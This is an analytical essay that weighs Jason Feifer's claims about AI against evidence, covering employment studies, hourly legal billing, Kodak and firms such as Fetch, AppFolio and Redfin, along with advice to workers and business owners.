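Shetland, the group of Scottish islands that includes Fair Isle, fits the story better. Women there sold coarse hand-knitted stockings to Dutch fishermen and merchants until the trade declined, partly because of war and partly from competition with machines. From about the 1830s many turned to fine lace shawls, which machines couldn't easily copy. The coloured Fair Isle patterns were on sale by mid-century and became a craze after the Prince of Wales wore one in the early 1920s. So some hand knitters did respond to machines with more inventive work, as Feifer says.

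The knitters didn't necessarily earn much from their work. Shetland merchants often paid them in tea and cloth instead of money, and women complained about this to a government commission in 1872. Feifer told TriNet that "what we ended up with was better", which is certainly true for people who buy jumpers.

### Jobs since ChatGPT

So far AI hasn't caused mass unemployment. The US unemployment rate was 4.3% in March 2026, almost the same as in March 2020, according to George's column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). George cites surveys from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta in which more than 90% of firms, on average, saw no effect of AI on employment over the previous three years. He also cites a Census Bureau study in which only about 5% of firms using AI reported any change in headcount, split almost evenly between increases and decreases. These results support Feifer's view that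 there has been no large net loss of jobs, though George concedes that firms' expectations lean towards cuts.

Young workers have done worse. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford followed millions of workers month by month, using records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They compared occupations that AI could affect heavily, such as software development and customer service, with less exposed ones, and allowed for other changes at each firm. Lichtenberg reports their main result as a 16% relative decline in employment since late 2022 for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held up. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks, which makes AI a likelier cause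 than a general slump in hiring. The evidence isn't conclusive, because technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic and borrowing had become more expensive.

Employers can shrink a workforce without dismissing anyone. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini studied CVs and job adverts covering about 62 million American workers. Firms that adopted generative AI came to employ fewer junior staff than firms that didn't, mainly because they hired fewer.

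Counts of layoffs miss the people those firms never hired. They can also mislead, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or not mention AI when it is the reason. The Philadelphia Inquirer suggests that technology companies might be telling investors whatever story is most likely to please them. The jobs that AI creates can also go to different people from those who lose work. George points out that building data centres has created heavy demand for the skilled trades, which helps electricians but does little for graphic designers.

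Freelance writers and illustrators don't show up in layoff counts either, because a client can just stop sending work. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), by Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu, covers about 1.4 million job posts on a large freelancing platform from July 2021 to July 2023. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for work such as writing and coding had fallen by 21% relative to posts for work that AI couldn't easily do. Posts for creating images fell by 17% after image generators arrived. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found smaller drops on the platform Upwork, of about 2% in jobs and 5% in monthly earnings for freelancers in writing and similar work, and a strong track record gave no protection. Both studies cover the first months of much weaker models than those of 2026, so the size of the effects could be quite different now.

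Feifer also expects AI to take the tedious parts of a job and leave people with the parts they like. *Worried about AI taking your job?* (Sharon Goldman, 2026) reports Anthropic research suggesting that this depends on the occupation. A radiologist or therapist might gain time with patients, but data entry workers, IT specialists and travel agents may find their jobs getting simpler with nothing better to fill the time. Molly Kinder, who studied AI and work at the Brookings Institution, says in Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI* (2026) that the creative workers she talks to fear losing the part of their work they love.

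### Advice to workers

Feifer advises workers to work out which parts of themselves are replaceable and to build on the rest. "I am not a writer," he told Angel. "I am a storyteller." AI might take over some of his writing, but he can tell stories on a stage, in a book, on a podcast or to a client with a problem. His own mission statement, "I tell stories in my own voice", doesn't mention magazines, newspapers or any other employer that could disappear.

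This is good advice for someone deciding what to try next. A laid-off reporter will probably consider more jobs if she thinks of herself as someone who finds things out rather than as a reporter. It worked for Feifer, who has moved from newspapers to magazines, podcasts and paid talks.

Feifer admits that he speaks "from a place of privilege", but thinks people throughout the economy have strengths they can build on. Many surely do, but they also need somebody to pay for them. Companies already know Feifer's voice and pay to hear it, but a medical transcriptionist could say that she helps doctors keep accurate records and still have nothing to sell to a clinic that has bought software to do the typing.

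Most people also need a first job before they have much of a voice. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, thinks about ten people with AI could now do most of what its staff of about 35 did. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he worries about what that means for people who learn by doing such work. Feifer once had a junior job at *Men's Health*.

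For experienced workers, the difficulty is usually money. Kinder describes a friend of almost 50 who lost her job at USAID, the American foreign aid agency, because of government cuts rather than AI. The best option she could find was to retrain as a teacher. She could truthfully describe both jobs as helping people, but teaching would pay 60% less.

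## How Feifer says businesses should adopt AI

Feifer has given most of his business advice in talks and podcasts, a piece at a time. Put in order, it comes to four steps:

1. Decide what the business is for, as opposed to what it has always done.
2. Find something that staff or customers already dislike.
3. Try AI on that.
4. Keep it if it works.

Only the third step involves AI. "Don't start with the technology," Feifer told Paychex in 2026. He could have given much the same advice about websites in 1998, which counts in its favour. Will Drover, an entrepreneurship professor quoted by TCU (2026), finds that nearly anyone who can describe an app in plain English can now build one, yet few people are building anything useful. They have a tool but no particular problem to solve, so Feifer's order seems right.

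### Purpose, and what happened to Kodak

At the 2023 TriNet event Feifer took his example of purpose from his own magazine's website. Articles by small-business owners often draw as many readers as articles by professional writers, or more. He said this is terrible for a company that exists to publish professional writers, but not for one that exists to serve readers. (Traffic is a rough measure of service, and an owner with a business to promote usually costs less than a journalist.)

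Feifer also says that Kodak should have seen itself as a memory business, not a film business, but Kodak largely did. It had sold memories in its advertising for most of a century. One of its engineers built a digital camera in 1975, and in 2001 the company bought Ofoto, a website for storing and sharing photographs. By 2005 it was selling more digital cameras in the United States than any other company. It still filed for bankruptcy in January 2012 and sold the photo site that year for about $24 million.

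Feifer could reply that Kodak never took the idea seriously, since it used Ofoto mainly to get people to order prints. But film had been enormously profitable, and digital cameras and online albums were not. Fujifilm, Kodak's Japanese rival, survived the same collapse by asking almost the opposite question. It looked for other uses for the chemistry it already knew, and ended up making skin cream and films for LCD screens. A company can use its purpose to work out what its customers want, but not whether supplying it will be profitable.

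### "Stop doing what people hate"

Feifer got this phrase from Jesse Cole, who nearly went bankrupt running a small baseball team in Savannah, Georgia. Cole asked what people hate about baseball, and the answers were that games are slow and boring and the food costs too much. So he renamed the team the Savannah Bananas, found players who would dance and do stunts, and included unlimited food in every ticket. None of these changes needed AI, and the Bananas now tour major-league stadiums.

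In the Paychex interview, Marks gave the example of a window and door company whose owner spent $10,000 on an app that listens to a salesperson's conversation with a customer and then drafts a quote for the salesperson to check. The company's five salespeople had always complained about the paperwork, and Marks said the app saves them hundreds of hours a year. If it saved 300 hours in its first year, it would have cost about $33 per hour saved. Feifer's favourite part was the complaints, because "that signal already existed" and nobody had taken it seriously.

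Complaints are an easy place to look for problems, but people also hate things that are good for them, so an owner should find out what a hated practice is for before getting rid of it. Feifer told TriNet that essays were "always a terrible way to assess" what students have absorbed, so ChatGPT is only breaking something already broken. Plenty of students would agree, but writing an essay is also how many of them discover that they haven't understood the subject, and a better exam wouldn't replace that.

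Some of the hardest changes are to practices that still work. China Widener, a vice chair of the consulting firm Deloitte, told Fortune (2026) that companies adopting AI are asking people to give up things that have worked for five, ten or twenty years. Nobody will complain about these practices, so Feifer's method won't find them.

### AI as a microwave oven

Feifer compares AI to a microwave oven, an amazing technology that nobody uses for every meal. A microwave reheats pizza well but makes a bad steak dinner, and he learned from experience that an egg will explode in one. People know what microwaves are good for because they have had decades to try them. With AI, he told Paychex, "we are functionally putting everything in the microwave", and only some of those uses will turn out to suit it.

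Feifer concludes that a business needn't do something with AI just because another business does. When a financial company's HR staff asked him whether AI would replace HR, he said that some startup had surely built a tool for that, but this didn't mean people would want it.

Lessons about AI go out of date quickly, and they are also hard to learn because AI's mistakes, unlike an exploded egg, often look like good work. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and they found out only after the other side couldn't locate the cases. A judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Experiments are safest where the stakes are low and somebody can check the result easily, as the window company's salespeople can. Feifer told TriNet that law should be conservative about AI because people's lives and businesses depend on it, and that finance has strict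 rules for good reason.

People also misjudge how much AI is helping them. In a 2025 experiment, METR timed 16 experienced programmers on real tasks, with and without AI. Afterwards the programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. Models have since improved so much that the slowdown is probably out of date. The misjudgement matters more than the slowdown for Feifer's fourth step, because an owner who wants to keep what works has to know how long the job took before AI.

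### The lawyers who didn't want to be faster

Feifer's main story about AI comes from a regional law firm's retreat in San Francisco, where he gave his usual talk about change to hundreds of lawyers. Almost every question afterwards was about ChatGPT. (When this happened is unclear. He told Paychex it was at the very beginning of ChatGPT's time on the market, but in September 2023 he had told TriNet it was "about a year ago", before anyone could have used ChatGPT.)

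He asked the firm's chief executive why the lawyers were so interested. The chief executive said they were worried about losing money but wouldn't say so aloud. They charged by the hour, and they expected AI to write legal motions, or at least help them write motions much faster.

"Fantastic," said Feifer. Clients hate billable hours, and it infuriates him to see how much he has paid for a lawyer to answer his email. He thinks the system survives because people have no incentive to change it. He often says that people throw away what breaks at home but keep what breaks at work. In his view, AI supplies the incentive by making systems that already work badly unusable. The chief executive agreed, and had just hired an AI expert. He planned to use the lawyers' spare time to serve people who couldn't afford the firm.

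Feifer is too quick to call the billable hour broken. Lawyers often can't tell how long a case will take. An hourly rate puts the risk of a long case on the client, while a fixed fee puts it on the firm. Firms kept the hourly rate partly because it paid them well, an incentive that clients dislike.

Hourly billing, though widely disliked, could suit clients better than fixed fees while AI is improving. Suppose a motion takes 10 hours at $400 an hour, and AI cuts the time to 4 hours. A firm that bills by the hour now charges $1,600 instead of $4,000. A firm with a fixed fee of $4,000 still collects $4,000 and has six hours left for other clients. The American Bar Association told lawyers in 2024 that if they bill by the hour, they may charge only for the time they spend, even when AI has made them faster. So clients who pay by the hour get the saving, at least until firms raise their hourly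 rates.

### Has any firm won the windfall?

A firm might want to switch because of the same arithmetic. In October 2023 Feifer predicted that the first law firm to replace hourly billing would gain a windfall, and that others would copy it.

Law firms were already charging fixed prices, so none could be the first to do so. ABA Journal cites a 2023 Bloomberg Law survey in which firms used alternatives to hourly billing for nearly a quarter of their work, and 53% had charged a flat fee within the past year. A fairer version of the prediction is that AI would make fixed prices so advantageous for some firm that the rest would have to follow.

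Several people think this has begun, though most of what they say is about the future. On the Lawyerist Podcast (2026), the legal analyst Jordan Furlong explained why the billable-hour model is starting to break down. In Stanford Law School's *Mathew Kerbis* (2026), a recorded talk, Kerbis cited an estimate by the software company Clio that AI can already automate 75% of a law firm's billable hours. But he was pitching his own company, which builds for what he thinks comes next, and clients may still be paying for the hours that AI could automate. Kiplinger's *The Billable Hour Is on Life Support* predicts that more lawyers will charge by the job and advises clients to ask their lawyers whether AI is saving them money.

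New firms are better evidence. *Meet the $100M AI startup that wants to kill the billable hour* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes Eudia, which started what it calls an AI-augmented law firm in September 2025. In England, the regulator approved Garfield.Law in spring 2025 to help small businesses recover unpaid debts, with letters starting at £2. Nobody could run a law firm staffed by people on £2 letters, so Garfield is close to what Feifer's chief executive had in mind.

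But the established firms haven't rushed to copy either of them. In January 2026 the Thomson Reuters Institute reported that American clients still paid about 90% of their law firm spending under standard hourly arrangements. The windfall hasn't yet been visible enough to change how most lawyers charge, but three years is a short time in law, and the prediction may still come true.

The chief executive's own plan might work for a regional firm. A commentary on Xira argues that small and mid-sized firms can replace lost revenue by serving people who currently go without a lawyer, but calls this "a fanciful plan" for firms at the top of the market, whose clients already buy all the legal work they can use.

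### AppFolio's messages and Fetch's week off

Feifer told TriNet about AppFolio, which makes software for property managers and had booked him for a talk. If a lift breaks, the manager has to work out which residents it affects, write to them, and perhaps translate the message into several languages. AppFolio's AI tools could do all of this at once. When the company asked its users what they hated about their jobs, they often said data entry, but they loved dealing with people.

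This is a good use of AI, because the message is routine and the manager knows whether the lift is broken. The rest was what AppFolio hoped would happen, but a landlord could instead use the saved time to give each manager twice as many buildings, and residents would then see less of their manager. Feifer suggested that happier residents stay longer and that managers could "maybe" charge them more rent, so residents might pay for the improvement themselves.

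Feifer told Paychex how Fetch, an app that gives shoppers points for uploading their receipts, got its staff to start using AI. In his account, the founder couldn't understand why adoption was so slow until employees told him they were too busy doing their jobs. He freed everyone from normal work for four days to learn an AI tool and build something with it, and the result was "absolutely transformative".

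The founder, Wes Schroll, gave a slightly different account to ICE, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, saying that he shut the company for "a whole week". About 1,000 employees formed 200 teams, chose their own projects and demonstrated them on the Friday. Agents of Scale's *From First Startup to AI-Powered Scale* also gives a full week. Perhaps Feifer left out the day of demonstrations. Besides lacking time, many employees had thought that using AI was cheating. Schroll had the company's rules on AI cut from four or five pages to half a page to make clear what they could do.

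Feifer doesn't mention how much staff time this took. A week for 1,000 people is about 20 years of one person's work, and Fetch has since kept Friday afternoons, roughly an eighth of the working week, free for learning about AI. Schroll said the original week "wasn't drastic enough". He may be right, but it was a large risk taken by a founder in a hurry, and it is an odd example for Feifer to use when he recommends small experiments. The only assessment of the results is also Schroll's own.

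A small business can do this on a smaller scale. In The Ecommerce Alley Podcast's *We Stopped All Work Every Friday To Learn AI*, the hosts say they spent six Fridays learning AI instead of working, lost thousands of dollars and went a month without growth. They claim the resulting automations now save well over $100,000 a year.

Giving staff free time to try AI works only if they trust the reason for it. According to Futurism, Meta's employees angrily rejected Mark Zuckerberg's offer of a companywide AI hackathon in June 2026, a month after the company had laid off 8,000 people. They objected because they had seen that efficiency could mean layoffs, not because they were too busy.

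### Privacy

Marks told Feifer that all of his clients worry about giving company data to ChatGPT or Claude. Feifer said he was no expert and couldn't advise anyone else, but that he doesn't hesitate to share his own. He hasn't seen good examples of an AI model revealing one company's secrets to another, and he thinks any one person's information is a tiny part of everything the models have absorbed. He compared sharing data with AI to letting Clear, an airport identity service, scan his face so he can get through faster.

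Feifer can reasonably make that choice about his own face, but a dentist or accountant holds other people's information and often has a legal duty to protect it. The grain of sand comparison also covers only one kind of leak, in which a model repeats something from its training data. In March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, and in 2025 a court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. A business owner can reduce these risks cheaply by paying for a business account with stricter terms and keeping customers' names out of it. Feifer mentions only a far more expensive solution, a private AI server for very rich people's homes.

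### Investing in the reaction to AI

Marks ended by asking what business Feifer would start with $10 million. He said he wouldn't put it into AI, because everyone else was doing that. He would look for "the great opportunity in reaction to AI", such as in-person experiences or services that involve a trusted human.

Feifer gave the example of Redfin, a property website. He said its founder had told him that it originally planned to get rid of estate agents, whom everyone called a waste of money. But buyers and sellers wanted a trusted person involved in the largest transaction of their lives, so Redfin grew by hiring a lot of agents.

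Redfin's example shows what customers want, but it is a poor guide to what to do with $10 million. The company lost money in every full year after it went public in 2017, partly because agents are expensive, and the mortgage company Rocket bought it in 2025 for a fraction of its peak value. The example also fits poorly with Feifer's other advice, because Redfin went wrong at first by believing people who said they hated paying agents.

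Human service can still be a good business when AI does the work around it. *The CEO using AI to double revenue with 1,000 fewer hires* (Lichtenberg, 2026) profiles B.J. Werzyn of West Shore Home, a home-improvement company. Werzyn says, "Nobody's going to replace the last mile," meaning the people who do the job in the customer's house. That supports Feifer's bet, though Werzyn is also using AI to double revenue while hiring 1,000 fewer people than the company would otherwise need.

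### Can a business afford to go slowly?

In 2023 Feifer told TriNet that experimenting with AI was "not a must", and that a business without time for it wasn't being left behind. He mentioned the Gartner hype cycle, a consulting firm's model in which expectations for a new technology rise sharply, fall, and then recover as people learn what it is good for. In 2026 he still saw no need to race. But he thinks first movers will get the best opportunities, and Everyday AI summarises him as expecting small competitors to overtake industry giants that don't change. He seems to mean that an owner can wait to use AI widely but shouldn't wait to look for the one change that matters.

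Many business owners have barely started using AI. The US Chamber of Commerce found in 2025 that 58% of small businesses were using generative AI, up from 40% a year earlier. The Census Bureau asks firms of all sizes whether they have recently used AI in any part of the business, and at the end of that year fewer than one in five said they had. Feifer guesses that the high numbers in such surveys include people who use ChatGPT to help with their emails, which probably explains much of the gap.

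Heavy use of AI doesn't guarantee that a business will have much more to sell, either. In 2026 the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised programmers' coding activity far more than it had raised software releases. People still have to decide what to build, test the software and find customers, and faster coding doesn't speed up those tasks as much.

AI is also unusually good at programming, so a plumber or a shop will probably gain less from it. They therefore lose less by waiting, and the tools will be better and easier to use next year. Waiting is riskier for a software company, because even a modest rise in releases could matter if its competitors get it first.

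Eric Vaughan, the chief executive of the software company IgniteTech, thinks companies that wait to adopt AI could fail. Lichtenberg (2025), in *This CEO laid off nearly 80% of his staff*, reports that Vaughan saw AI as an "existential" matter, gave employees paid time to learn it, and replaced nearly 80% of them when many resisted. Vaughan says he would do it again, and by his own figures the company has done very well. Nobody knows how IgniteTech would have done if it had kept its staff, so nobody can tell how much of its success came from AI and how much from cutting the payroll.

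Better evidence for starting early comes from American factories. Kristina McElheran and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, found that manufacturers that adopted AI became less productive at first, as they reorganised around it, but that early adopters later grew faster. Their data predate ChatGPT, and an app that drafts quotes is much easier to install than AI on a production line. But if reorganising the business is the slow part, as Feifer's view of AI as normal technology implies, a business that starts late could be years behind even with the latest model.
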